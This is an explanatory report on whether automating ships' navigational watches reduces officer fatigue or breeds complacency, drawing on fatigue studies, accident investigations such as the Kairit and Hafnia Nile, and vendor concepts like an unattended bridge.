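# Does Automating the Ship's Watch Reduce Fatigue or Breed Complacency? Human Supervision of Semi-Autonomous Vessels

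## What does a watchkeeper do, and which parts of the job are being automated?

A merchant ship sails day and night, so its deck officers take turns in charge of navigation. Each turn is called a watch and usually lasts four or six hours, and the officer on duty is the officer of the watch. That officer represents the master (the captain) and keeps the ship on its route and clear of rocks and other vessels. Machines have done part of this work for generations, starting with the steering. The newest systems also detect traffic, plan a course around it and steer the ship along that course. On a semi-autonomous vessel, automation does some or all of the routine navigation while a person supervises and can intervene.

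Shipowners and equipment makers say such systems relieve tired officers and prevent accidents. Accident investigators and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, answer that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails and slow to step in when it does.

### A night watch

On the evening of 12 October 2024, the cargo ship *Kairit* left the German port of Mukran for Immingham, England, with 4,400 tonnes of wheat. The master had the first watch and handed it over to the chief officer at midnight, according to *MV Kairit* (2025), the accident report by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit.

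The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces the rules for changing the watch from STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. The relieving officer reads the master's standing orders, then checks the ship's position, course, speed and draught, the tide and weather, the compass errors and the ships in sight. Crews keep the bridge dark so that they can see lights outside, and the relieving officer may not take charge until their eyes have adjusted. If the ship is avoiding a hazard, the officers must wait until it is clear before changing over. An officer who thinks the relieving officer is unfit must keep the watch and tell the master.

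The hours that follow consist mostly of checks. The officer compares the ship's position with the planned route, watches the radar, listens to the radio and looks out of the window. When another ship approaches, the officer takes its compass bearing several times. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on course to collide. Close to a very large ship or a tow, there can be a risk of collision even when the bearing changes. Once a watch, the officer works out the compass error and tests the autopilot by hand.

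By day and in good conditions the officer may do all this alone, provided that help can reach the bridge at once. At night a look-out joins the officer, with no other task than to watch and listen. In special conditions a helmsman joins them to steer. In *B0*, a paper from the equipment maker ABB, Lehtovaara and Tervo label these three levels of manning B1, B2 and B3. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the standard for the look-out in Rule 5 of its *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* (COLREGs). Every vessel must at all times keep a proper look-out by sight, hearing and all other suitable means, so as to appraise the situation and the risk of collision fully. Whether cameras and microphones could meet that rule without a person is in dispute.

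The master is usually asleep during these hours, and STCW lists when the officer must call:

- fog or other poor visibility, present or expected
- worrying traffic, or trouble holding the course
- land or a buoy that fails to appear on time, or appears when it should not
- a breakdown of the engines, steering, radio or essential navigation equipment
- heavy weather that might damage the ship, ice, or a drifting wreck
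- any other emergency, and any doubt at all

Calling does not excuse waiting. If the ship needs to turn at once, the officer turns it.

At 0505 the *Kairit* entered a traffic separation scheme (a set of one-way lanes for ships) off Falsterbo, at the southern tip of Sweden. The chief officer, who had sent the able seaman on a routine safety check, fell asleep in a chair. The ship nearly ran aground in Danish waters.

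### What the machines do

The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships* (1999) divides a navigational watch into five functions: navigation, manoeuvring, communication, steering and look-out. Steering was automated first. An autopilot holds a compass heading by moving the rudder. A track-control system follows a planned route, correcting for wind and current that push the ship sideways. STCW describes it as highly dangerous, under automatic steering, to let trouble develop until an officer without assistance must break off the look-out to take emergency action, so someone has to take the wheel in good time.

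Radar plotting was automated next. Officers once plotted each echo by hand to see where it was going, but the automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) now does this continuously. It uses successive echoes to calculate the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance at which two ships will pass if both hold course and speed, and the time left until then. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the time is t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² and the distance is |**r** + t**v**|. For example, suppose a ship is six nautical miles ahead and one mile to the right, heading the opposite way, and both vessels are making 15 knots. They close at 30 knots, so they will pass one mile apart in 12 minutes. If either ship turns, this calculation is out of date. The officer sets limits for distance and time, and an alarm sounds when a ship falls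 inside them.

Besides radar, a watchkeeper can use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to track other ships. Ships fitted with AIS broadcast their name, position, course and speed, which helps where radar has blind spots, but the watchkeeper then depends on what the other ship transmits.

The electronic chart display, ECDIS, has taken over plotting the ship's position, which it shows continuously from satellite signals. It can also sound an alarm when danger lies ahead, such as when the ship is about to cross the safety contour, a depth line that marks off water too shallow for it. In narrow waters these alarms sound so often that they distract. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, a study by Danish and British accident investigators, found that some officers disabled or silenced the alarms, while others accepted them without looking into the cause. The investigators found this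 understandable in a buoyed channel with a pilot on board, but less so on coastal and open-sea passages, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer needs them more. They also cite a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

The bridge watch alarm (BNWAS) monitors the officer on watch. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), the alarm stays dormant for 3 to 12 minutes, a period that only the master can change. Then a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody presses a reset, a buzzer sounds after 15 seconds, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is. After another 90 seconds, or up to three minutes on larger ships, the alarm also alerts other crew. On the longest setting, an officer who falls asleep just after a reset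 can sleep for twelve and a half minutes before the master hears anything. A ship at 15 knots covers just over three nautical miles in that time.

One press of a button restarts the watch alarm's clock, so the alarm is a poor test of whether the person pressing it is looking outside. The 2002 standard also allowed an automatic mode, which ran only while the autopilot or track control was on. Lloyd's Register told shipowners that the IMO had since advised against using this mode. Crews can also switch the alarm off altogether. Schuler (2025), in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*, reported that an officer alone on watch on the *NCL Salten* admitted to falling asleep before the ship ran aground. Inspectors confirmed that the watch alarm had been off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*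 (2025). The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, MAIB (2023), warned owners that crews often bypassed both the watch alarm and the requirement for a night look-out.

Cameras are now taking on part of the look-out. Avikus (2025), a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, sells a system called HiNAS Navigation that combines camera images with AIS and radar-plotting data and warns the crew of dangers. Infrared cameras can also keep a look-out in the dark. In *The digital crew member comes of age*, an account from ABB, which makes such systems, Kalevi Tervo, who co-wrote the B0 paper, acknowledges that an electronic look-out responds instantly and very accurately but lacks a human's expectations and memory. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant who worked with ABB on the research, adds that a human look-out knows the passage plan and may step in when the officer is distracted.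 Tervo therefore thinks the electronic look-out is most useful in good weather on the open sea, where little changes.

The last two steps are advice on avoiding a collision and the avoidance itself. ABS (2025), an American classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships), describes another Avikus product, HiNAS Control, as doing both. The system suggests a route and speed, and it controls the steering and engine speed to follow a track and avoid other ships. The difference matters to the officer because the ship stays on its old course if nobody follows the advice, but a system that controls the rudder will alter course unless somebody stops it.

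These systems are no longer limited to one-off trials. In 2026 DNV, a Norwegian classification society, granted type approval to Avikus's HiNAS Control, so owners can install it on many kinds of ship without further verification. The South Korean carrier HMM ordered it for 40 ships in January 2026, and Marine Link (2026) reported that over 100 units had been supplied to existing large commercial ships.

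Evidence that the software navigates sensibly comes largely from its makers. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that the German company Anschütz put its system through more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord and judged the results excellent. Another firm, Robosys, asked people in an Australian bridge simulator to tell its software's courses from human ones. The company's chief strategy officer said the software's choices fell in the middle of the range, with people's at the extremes. These results are encouraging about the software, but neither trial, as described, tested whether an officer watching it would catch a bad choice.

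### Where the supervisor is

A person can supervise this equipment from the bridge, from elsewhere on the ship or from the shore. The supervisor's job differs in each case, so evidence about one may not apply to another.

When an officer is on the bridge, the automation navigates and the officer monitors it, as with HiNAS Control today. Marine Link's report on the HMM order describes a system that navigates without crew intervention, while Avikus' *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance* states that a certified officer must always be on the bridge, ready to override it. Both can be true, because the officer's job is to be present for hours beside a system that mostly needs no intervention. The officer can gain control through a handover, in which the automation detects a problem and passes control to the officer, or a takeover, in which the officer notices the problem and takes control.

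On a periodically unattended bridge, nobody keeps watch for limited periods in defined conditions, while an officer on call rests or does other work. STCW currently forbids leaving the bridge unattended at any time, and the idea is still in concept studies, such as the one for a large ore carrier that ABS (2026) announced in June. Lehtovaara and Tervo propose that the officer may leave only in good weather and clear visibility, with no land in the forward sector, no radio traffic and no ship due to pass too close or too soon. The engine room would also have to be running safely without an engineer present. Before leaving, the officer would test the equipment and alarms and make a log entry. If any condition were no longer met, an alarm would call the officer and then, if necessary, the master.

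The plan depends on early warning. Lehtovaara and Tervo take 96 nautical miles as the outer limit of radar range. Two ships that far apart, approaching each other at 15 knots each, would meet after three hours and 12 minutes. That range is generous, since STCW warns that small or poor echoes may escape detection, and a fishing boat will show up much later than a tanker. An officer in a cabin also has little chance of making a takeover, so the plan depends almost entirely on the handover.

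The remaining arrangement puts the supervisor in a remote operations centre, a control room ashore that monitors or steers one or more ships. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes a Norwegian design for watching several ships at once. The screens normally show operators only the most critical information about each ship. If one ship has a problem, an alert sounds and the screens change to a full view of it. If several ships need help at the same time, the operators pass responsibility to another crew. The supervisor may therefore have to make sense of a situation from scratch, on a ship they were barely watching. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) describes the MASS Code, the new safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, under which the master remains responsible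 even when ashore.

### Fatigue, workload and attention

Fatigue has two sources, and they may call for opposite remedies. One is lost sleep. An officer woken twice by alarms while off watch starts the next watch short of sleep, however quiet that watch is. IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping* requires extra rest for seafarers when call-outs disturb their normal rest. The other source is monotony. Monitoring with little to do can cause passive fatigue, even after a full night's sleep. Lehtovaara and Tervo give the example of an officer crossing an ocean in clear weather who spends an entire watch looking at radar screens and an empty sea, without touching any equipment. Taking work away from officers may let them sleep more, but it may also make their watches duller. The chief officer of the *Kairit*, seated on the bridge at about five in the morning, was exposed to both kinds of fatigue.

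Workload is the attention and effort a task demands. ECDIS lowered it by ending most manual plotting of positions, and officers in the Danish and British study named the time saved as the main benefit of ECDIS, Seatrade Maritime reported. The investigators presumed that officers use that time to keep a lookout and study the traffic.

Situation awareness means noticing what is around the ship, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. An officer can have it for one danger while losing it for another. West P&I's *The use of ECDIS Alarms* describes how the officer on the *CSL Thames* was busy avoiding other ships and did not follow the vessel's position on the chart, and the ship ran aground. ECDIS had given a visual alert, but someone had disconnected the sound.

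Automation complacency is checking a system less often than its risk of failure warrants. An inspector's note from 2018, quoted in the ECDIS study, describes a ship that sailed from Basra to Fujairah on GPS positions alone, without once checking them by radar or by sight. The officers whom the investigators interviewed made the fair point that such checks seldom find anything. Whether the ship's crew were complacent depends on how often they should have checked, which is hard to settle when equipment fails very rarely.

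Automation bias is following a system's advice, or its silence, despite other evidence against it. DMAIB found that some officers took the closest point of approach from AIS at face value, partly because it was usually right and they no longer considered where the figure came from. An officer on a cruise ship said, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should." The habit becomes bias when an officer relies on a reassuring AIS figure even though the radar or the view from the window points to a collision.

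### The two claims

Lehtovaara and Tervo argue that an officer with nothing to do on the open ocean grows mentally tired and may react too late to a danger that an alert officer would have foreseen. If automation lets the crew rest or do other work during those hours, they will be fresher when the ship reaches busy coastal waters. Lehtovaara and Tervo also believe that a bridge team will be more alert when warned of danger than when it builds slowly, though they offer no trial in support. DNV (2023) similarly said that HiNAS Control, which keeps the officer on the bridge, reduces fatigue by assisting navigators. Owners talk more about workload. Avikus quotes H-Line Shipping, which ordered systems for a fleet of 30 vessels, as wanting to reduce workload and make its voyages safer.

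Andrew Moll, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, wrote in MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that "humans do not make good monitors" and that those with too little to do will find something else to occupy them. Moll had in mind a run of collisions that included the *Solong* striking the anchored *Stena Immaculate* in 2025. People can also be reluctant, Moll wrote, to use the functions that would alert them to trouble. Moll called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role rather than for less technology. The concern is greater when the ship also steers itself around traffic, because an officer who already ignores the radar alarm must then catch the rare mistakes of a system that is nearly always right.

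## How tired are watchkeepers, and how many accidents does fatigue cause?

Many officers admit to having fallen asleep on watch. In Cardiff University research reported in 2006, as many as one watchkeeper in four said they had done so, and 53% said they had no opportunity for six hours of unbroken sleep. In a Swedish survey from 2008 and 2010, about 70% of officers said they had nodded off on watch at least once in their careers. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on Horizon, a European research project, cites both studies. These self-reports depend on what officers remember and will admit to, and the Swedish figure covers whole careers, so they are weak evidence of how often officers fall asleep on any given night.

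### Watch systems and rest rules

An officer's sleep depends first on how many officers share the watch. Three officers can each work four hours on and eight off (4/8), which adds up to eight hours of watch a day. Two officers usually work six on and six off (6/6), which adds up to twelve hours. The 6/6 pattern is most common on smaller ships in coastal and short-sea trades, where the master is often one of the two. Some ships with two watchkeepers use eight on and eight off (8/8). This also averages twelve hours a day, but each officer's watch times change from day to day and repeat every two days.

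International rest rules allow seafarers to work up to 91 hours a week. The International Labour Organization (ILO) limits in MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014) require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days (168 hours). STCW has the same weekly minimum. Seafarers may split each day's rest into no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long, with no more than 14 hours between periods. In exceptional circumstances, a government can allow 98 hours of work a week for up to two weeks, according to Project Horizon (2012).

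On 6/6, the watches alone take 84 hours a week, which leaves seven hours within the normal limit for cargo, mooring, inspections, drills and paperwork. The ILO convention lets states choose a limit of 72 hours' work a week instead, which a 6/6 officer would exceed just by standing watches.

### One day of six on, six off

Suppose an officer stands watch from midnight to 0600 and from noon to 1800. The officer has twelve hours off, but spends part of them eating, doing an hour of paperwork and getting ready for the next watch, which leaves less time for sleep.

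| | 0600 to noon | 1800 to midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Off watch | 6 h | 6 h |
| Meal | −30 min | −30 min |
| Paperwork | none | −60 min |
| Winding down and falling asleep | −45 min | −45 min |
| Washing and dressing | −20 min | −20 min |
| Arriving early for the handover | −10 min | −10 min |
| Left for sleep | 4 h 15 min | 3 h 15 min |

Most of these deductions are illustrative, but the 45 minutes for winding down comes from Warsash Maritime Academy and Stress Research Institute's *Investigation of the 8-hours on/8-hours off Seafarer Watch Keeping System* (2016), which took the figure from Horizon's results.

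The officer has seven and a half hours for sleep, but the longest unbroken stretch is four and a quarter. Moving the paperwork to the morning would only swap the lengths of the two stretches. The evening stretch is hard to use because it starts at 2015, and the 2016 researchers' computer model predicts that someone who is neither a morning nor an evening person wouldn't fall asleep until about 2205 on this schedule. That leaves an hour and 25 minutes of sleep before the officer has to get up, for a daily total of five hours and 40 minutes. Horizon's volunteers slept about as long on 6/6, typically three to four hours in one sleep and two to three in another.

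Two officers who alternate watches of exactly six hours have no spare time for a handover. If each arrives ten minutes early, neither gets the unbroken six hours of rest that the rules require.

### Why the hours after midnight are worst

People get sleepier the longer they have been awake, but they also have a body clock, a rhythm of about 24 hours that promotes sleep at night and wakefulness by day. An officer standing watch at 0400 or trying to sleep at 1500 is working against that rhythm. The 2016 model predicts that a typical person who is off watch from noon to 1800 will manage to sleep then on only one day in three. *The Sleep Regularity Index*, a paper on US Navy watch schedules, cautions that an off period's value for sleep may depend on its time of day as well as its length.

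Time awake and the body clock both make watchkeepers sleepier towards the end of a night watch. The 2016 study compared 6/6 and 8/8 watches aboard British dredgers. Between 0200 and 0400, the crew on 8/8 were sleepier because they had been on watch since 2000 hours. Between 0400 and 0600, the crew on 6/6 were sleepier because they had been up since midnight, while a fresh 8/8 watch had just taken over. The chief officer of the *Kairit* fell asleep at about 0505, on a watch that had begun at midnight.

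### Measurements in simulators and at sea

Horizon put 90 deck and engineer officers through seven days of simulated voyages at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and Warsash Maritime Academy in Southampton. At Chalmers, 30 officers worked 4/8 and 20 worked 6/6, while all 40 at Warsash worked 6/6. Every hour on watch, they rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). They took a reaction test before and after each watch, and on some watches they wore electrodes that recorded brain activity. Staff reset the simulator between watches so that each officer unknowingly sailed the same stretch of sea as the previous one.

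At Chalmers, officers on 6/6 averaged 4.6 on the sleepiness scale and slept 162 minutes per off period, while those on 4/8 averaged 3.9 and slept 211 minutes. On both systems, about 40% of those on the watch that began at midnight fell asleep at least once, which the researchers defined as at least 20 seconds of light sleep. The groups were small, and the 40% on 4/8 was four people. Overall, more officers fell asleep on watch under 6/6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reaction times did not differ between the systems.

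The 6/6 officers also worked more hours, 90 in the week against 64. Horizon therefore compared a ship with two watchkeepers to one with three, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the timing of the watches.

Losing a single rest period affected sleepiness about three times as much as the choice of watch system did. Once during the week, researchers kept the Chalmers officers awake and working through an off period, as a port call might. On the next watch, average sleepiness was 6.7 on 6/6, against 4.6 on a comparable watch without the disturbance. On 4/8 it was 6.5 against 4.2. Reactions also slowed on 4/8, from 283 to 306 milliseconds.

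It is less clear that tired officers navigated worse. Project Horizon's brochure reported that they seemed to find unexpected events, such as collision avoidance, harder as the week went on. But in the detailed results, the Warsash officers followed the collision regulations about as well at the end of the week as at the start, and the Chalmers officers on 4/8 got slightly better at a close encounter with another ship, probably through practice. Watch handovers did get worse at Warsash, where the average completeness score fell from 4.4 to 3.3. The instructors stepped in before any collision or grounding, so the trial could not show how many accidents these officers would have had.

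*Sleep, Sleepiness, and Neurobehavioral Performance While on Watch* (Van Leeuwen and Kircher, 2013) reports separately on the 30 Horizon officers who worked the 4/8 schedule. A third of them slept during at least one watch when their brain activity was recorded. Because the officers are the same, the paper is not independent support for Horizon.

Findings from real ships are weaker but point the same way. For *Fatigue at sea* (2007), Lützhöft, Thorslund and colleagues spent three to five days aboard each of 13 cargo ships and analysed data from 30 watchkeepers on 6/6 or 4/8. Those on 6/6 tended to be sleepier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 2.7% of all sleepiness ratings were 8 or 9, which meant the officer was struggling to stay awake, and 82% of those came from officers on 6/6. Reactions were significantly slower after night watches than after day watches. The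 researchers suspected that officers had played down their sleepiness, since some were worried about being observed. All 13 shipping companies they interviewed agreed that officers' work was sensitive to fatigue, but none regarded fatigue as a problem in normal conditions.

The dredger study is a better test of the roster itself, because crews work the same number of hours on 6/6 and 8/8. Researchers followed deck officers and able seamen on five ships, and 28 people completed three weeks on each system, with leave in between. Half started with 6/6 and half with 8/8. On 6/6, 9.3% of sleepiness ratings were 7 or higher, the level at which people risk brief involuntary sleeps, compared with 3.0% on 8/8. The average sleep lasted 256 minutes on 6/6 and 324 on 8/8. But crews had four off periods every two days on 6/6 and three on 8/8, so longer sleeps don't necessarily mean more sleep per day.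 For a typical person, the model predicted about five and a half hours a day on 8/8 and between five and five and a half on 6/6. The main benefit of 8/8 therefore seems to be sleep that is less broken up.

The researchers acknowledged that the participants knew which system they were on and may have wanted 8/8 to look good. Bad weather and repairs also kept putting the crews back on day work. On 6/6, high sleepiness ratings were more common on the 0600 to noon watch (11.0%) than on the midnight watch (8.4%), the reverse of what the model predicts. The researchers explain low night-time ratings in general by saying that very sleepy people judge their own sleepiness badly.

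A ship cannot simply switch to 8/8 either, because an officer on that pattern gets only eight hours of rest in some 24-hour periods, below the ILO's ten-hour minimum. One of the dredgers had to go back to 6/6 when it worked outside UK waters.

### Fatigue in the accident records

These measurements are at least ten years old, and they count sleepy officers rather than accidents. MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004), the best-known source on accidents, covered 66 collisions, groundings, contacts and near misses between 1994 and 2003. MAIB judged that fatigue had contributed to 82% of the groundings that happened between midnight and 0600, not 82% of all groundings. A third of all the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night, according to *Review of the Principles for Establishing the Safe Manning Levels of Ships* (2006), a paper the UK submitted to IMO.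 The most common failing on ships in collisions was a poor look-out, which MAIB found on two-thirds of them.

The UK paper also cites a Swedish study of 32 collisions and groundings between 1997 and 2002, of which 84% happened between 2300 and 0800. Those nine hours had about nine times as many accidents per hour as the rest of the day. Some of that excess must be due to darkness and to fewer people being awake to notice a mistake.

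Estimates for accidents as a whole are much lower. Houtman, Miedema and colleagues (2005), in *Fatigue in the shipping industry*, reviewed Dutch and international records and concluded that fatigue may have been a cause in 11% to 23% of collisions and groundings. They thought this range was too low because officers seldom admit to having been asleep. They also had too few cases to say whether 6/6 led to more accidents than other watch systems.

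Some watchkeepers still stand night watches alone. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of 81 investigations completed since 2009 involved a sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both.

### The *Hafnia Nile*

In July 2024 the loaded tanker *Hafnia Nile*, making 14 knots, struck the anchored tanker *Ceres I* in the South China Sea. The resulting fire killed one person. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau published its findings at the end of December 2025, and The Maritime Executive's *Singapore Cites Fatigue, Manning and Safety Culture in Fatal 2024 Accident* (2026) summarises them.

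The officer of the watch was the second mate, who had just joined the ship in Singapore after travelling overnight from Colombo via Kuala Lumpur. The second mate reported having had two hours of rest in 38.5 hours, interrupted by an unannounced fire-alarm test. The master told investigators that the chief mate did not usually take the first watch after a long port stay, because the work in port was so tiring. Under this arrangement, the second mate took the watch that night.

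At about 0540 the second mate of the *Hafnia Nile* left the wheelhouse to prepare two reports in the chartroom, behind a curtain, though the reports could have waited until the next day. This left an able seafarer alone at the front of the bridge, and the crew had silenced or switched off the radar alarms. The second mate came back at 0601, saw an anchored tanker very close and put the rudder hard to starboard. The *Hafnia Nile* hit the tanker's anchor chain a minute later.

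Sleep loss may well have affected the second mate's judgement, but a rested officer behind the same curtain would not have seen the *Ceres I* either. The Singapore authorities charged the second mate and the able seafarer over how they had kept the watch. The Nautical Institute's *Fatigue contributes to catastrophe* (2026) instead drew the lesson that companies should count the journey to a ship as working time, because otherwise an officer can arrive exhausted and still have a perfect rest record.

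### How strong is the case against fatigue?

Nobody can measure an officer's tiredness after an accident. Investigators infer it from the roster, the time of day, interviews and the rest records, which are often false. The cargo ship *Danio* ran aground on the Farne Islands, off north-east England, at 0330 on 16 March 2013, while the chief officer was asleep. The crew logged their hours in a spreadsheet that turned a cell red when someone exceeded the limits, and they changed the entry until the red disappeared. The chief officer's record for 14 March showed 14 hours of work, the most the rules allow in a day. MAIB found that the officer had worked 17, having recorded only two of the five hours spent supervising cargo in port. *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions* blames such falsification for the failure of the IMO's attempts to regulate working hours.

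False records hide fatigue, but accident data may exaggerate its effect. An investigator who finds a 6/6 roster and a grounding at 0330 can easily blame fatigue. Yet many officers work the same roster every night without running aground, and accident reports do not count them. Ships on 6/6 also tend to trade along coasts, where grounding is more likely anyway. To find out how much fatigue raises the risk, researchers would need sleep histories from comparable ships that had no accident. They would also need to agree on what they were measuring, and Akhtar (2014) points out that fatigue has no accepted definition. Riviera (2025) reported that MAIB's investigators also find lone watchkeepers worn down by constant monitoring, which is a different problem from lost sleep.

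When the officer was asleep, as on the *Danio*, the evidence that fatigue caused the accident is about as strong as it can be. For collisions and groundings overall, the 11% to 23% from Houtman and colleagues is a rough estimate of the share caused by fatigue, and probably a low one. The 82% figure should be used only for groundings in the small hours.

Officers' fatigue may come from work other than navigation. The *Danio* had called at ten ports in six weeks, and its chief officer had managed the cargo at each one and stood watch for twelve hours a day at sea. When the *Jambo* went aground in Scotland in 2003, its chief officer had last had the chance of a full night's sleep four nights earlier. Consultants for MAIB blamed the constant switching between night work at sea and day work in port, according to Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system*.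 Crews have also shrunk. Akhtar notes that a very large oil tanker may now carry 22 people, whereas 25 years earlier it would have carried 40 to 50.

After its 2004 study, MAIB called for at least three watchkeepers on such ships, including the master. The UK took the proposal to the IMO, where too few other countries supported it, and MAIB repeated the call after the *Danio* accident. Houtman and colleagues had estimated that an additional officer would cost the employer €99,000 to €121,000 a year, and that the EU's short-sea fleet would need about 2,500 more seafarers.

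## Does handing navigation to a machine make officers less tired?

On a ship with only two watchkeepers, a machine that took over part of the watch could shorten their hours on duty. It would also work at the time of night when people do the job worst, so a fair test would compare it with a tired officer, not an alert one.

Automation might help more than any new roster if it protected one long sleep a night, because losing a rest period affected Horizon's officers far more than the choice of watch system did. *Alert*, a plan by the Dutch research institute MARIN for a three-year project, similarly argues that new watch schedules did little for crews when the total hours on watch stayed the same.

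Automation can take over tasks from an officer who remains on the bridge, or it can let the officer leave. With products now on sale, such as HiNAS Control, the officer stays on the bridge.

### Fewer tasks on the same watch

A direct test would measure the same officers' sleepiness on similar watches with and without the automation, as Horizon did for rosters. None of the trials below did quite that.

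Expecting a crew shortage in domestic shipping, the Japanese engineers Shimono, Matsuda and Fukuto built a bridge that one person could run largely by voice. In *Design and Evaluation of Sole Watch Keeping System* (2000), they compared it on board a ship with the usual watch of two and reported that it was physically and mentally comfortable. That is encouraging, but a comfortable officer can still be sleepy. The system also removed a colleague as well as tasks, and the National Academies' *Managing the Human Factors Aspects of Change*, an American review from 1990, warns that a lone officer has nobody to help them stay awake.

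The same review describes two European studies of one-person bridges, which had conflicting results. Officers on Norwegian ships were generally satisfied with their workload and stress levels, but they worked alone only in open water and good conditions, and could call for company whenever they wanted. A two-year study of ten West German ships found objective signs of stress. The officers had only partly adapted to night watches, even though they generally kept the same hours for months, and the researchers recommended having two people on the bridge at all times. Neither study separated the effect of the equipment from the effect of being alone.

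*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulator experiment that did isolate the autopilot's effect. Sixteen students took a small cargo ship through a Danish fjord, once by hand and once on autopilot. Half of them also had a heavy load of side tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang. The researchers froze the simulator at unpredictable moments and asked about nearby ships, the depth of water and the next turn. Students did worse on autopilot, mainly on questions about what was coming next. The side tasks lowered scores about as much on autopilot as by hand, so the autopilot did not make up for a heavy workload.

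However, students using autopilot were slightly better at naming the buildings on the shore ahead. They seem to have had attention to spare for their surroundings, though the researchers did not test whether the difference was more than chance. The students had no nautical training, and nobody measured how sleepy they were.

Less work can make a person more tired because monitoring still demands attention but provides little stimulation. Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and passive fatigue states*, distinguish this passive fatigue from active fatigue, which comes from making constant adjustments. Someone steering by hand keeps correcting the ship's heading and seeing the result, while someone watching an autopilot may go an hour without doing anything that affects the ship. According to the National Academies, so little stimulation lowers nervous system arousal and causes boredom and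 sleepiness. Officers who are already short of sleep probably suffer most, because activity was helping to keep them awake.

Psychologists have produced this effect in drivers. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, tired some drivers with gusts of wind and others by letting the car drive itself. When a van pulled out at the end of the drive, the drivers from the automated car were the slowest to brake and steer. A delay of a fraction of a second matters little at sea, where an officer usually has minutes to react. The loss of engagement is a greater concern because a watch lasts far longer than these drives, which took at most about 50 minutes.

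Li, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue*, measured sleepiness in people controlling a simulated ship from the shore. Six postgraduate navigation students each did a four-hour session in the morning and another in the evening. On the nine-point Karolinska scale that Horizon used, they averaged 2.9 in the morning and 4.7 in the evening. Sleepiness rose for the first hour and a half to two hours and then levelled off, while workload ratings stayed about the same. The evening session ended at 2300, before the hours when sleepiness is worst, and the students left the simulator every 25 minutes for tests, which must have broken the monotony. The study shows that remote operators get sleepy, but it can't show whether they get sleepier than officers on a bridge because it had no conventional watch for comparison.

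Automation that removes tasks is therefore most likely to help an officer who has too many, as in heavy traffic. On a quiet sea at 0400 the officer has few tasks, and removing them may make the officer more tired. DNV's statement that HiNAS Control reduces fatigue is plausible for busy hours, but measurements are needed to show whether it also holds during quiet ones.

### Leaving the bridge

An officer who is in bed is not suffering from passive fatigue. That is the attraction of the periodically unattended bridge, which ABB calls B0. It is a vendor's proposal, published in 2018, and Lehtovaara and Tervo put provisional numbers on each step:

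1. The officer checks that the sea is clear. There must be no ship, land or shallow water within ten nautical miles on any side, and nothing within 96 miles in the sector 45 degrees either side of the planned track. No ship may be due to pass within a mile in the next two hours. Areas with heavy traffic or shore-based traffic control are ruled out, as are rough seas and ice.
2. Once the officer has completed the tests and the log entry, cameras and microphones take over the look-out, alongside radar and AIS. Software identifies ships and land in the pictures. At least two independent sources must cover everything the system monitors.
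3. The system calls the officer if, for instance, a ship comes too close, land appears ahead or a sensor fails. An engine-room alarm that requires an engineer also brings the officer back.
4. The officer has an hour: up to 15 minutes to reach the bridge and up to 45 for their eyes to adjust to the dark and to assess the situation.

Even if nothing happens, the officer must return after a set time to check the conditions again. The limit in hours is T = R/v − 1, where R is the radar range in nautical miles and v is the ship's speed in knots. This brings the officer back an hour before the ship reaches the edge of the area the radar showed at the start. With a range of 96 miles, a ship at 10 knots gets 8 hours and 36 minutes, and one at 15 knots gets 5 hours and 24 minutes. A ship at 20 knots gets 3 hours and 48 minutes, which is less than a normal watch.

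The hour's notice also depends on detecting things early. In ABB's *The Bridge Zero concept and the lookout requirements*, Tervo and Lehtovaara describe a test near Helsinki in which a camera on a stationary ship picked out a seven-metre boat 6.8 kilometres away. They calculate that a person would see such a boat only at 5.2 kilometres. But a ship at 15 knots covers 6.8 kilometres in under 15 minutes, and an officer could need all of that time to get from a cabin to the bridge. The camera was also zoomed in to a view 2.3 degrees wide. It would need about 39 such views to cover the 90-degree forward sector, so it must either scan or be pointed by another sensor. The test took place in clear weather with two boats whose positions the team knew.

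It is also unclear how well the officer would sleep. Under the 2018 proposal, the crew receive radio traffic as recorded messages and must confirm within a set time that they have listened to them, so an officer with this duty cannot sleep through a message. Lehtovaara and Tervo also suggest that officers use the time for work that keeps them more alert, and that most of the crew could keep something closer to office hours during an ocean crossing. These aims are reasonable, but an officer who does paperwork at 0300 gets no more rest than one on watch.

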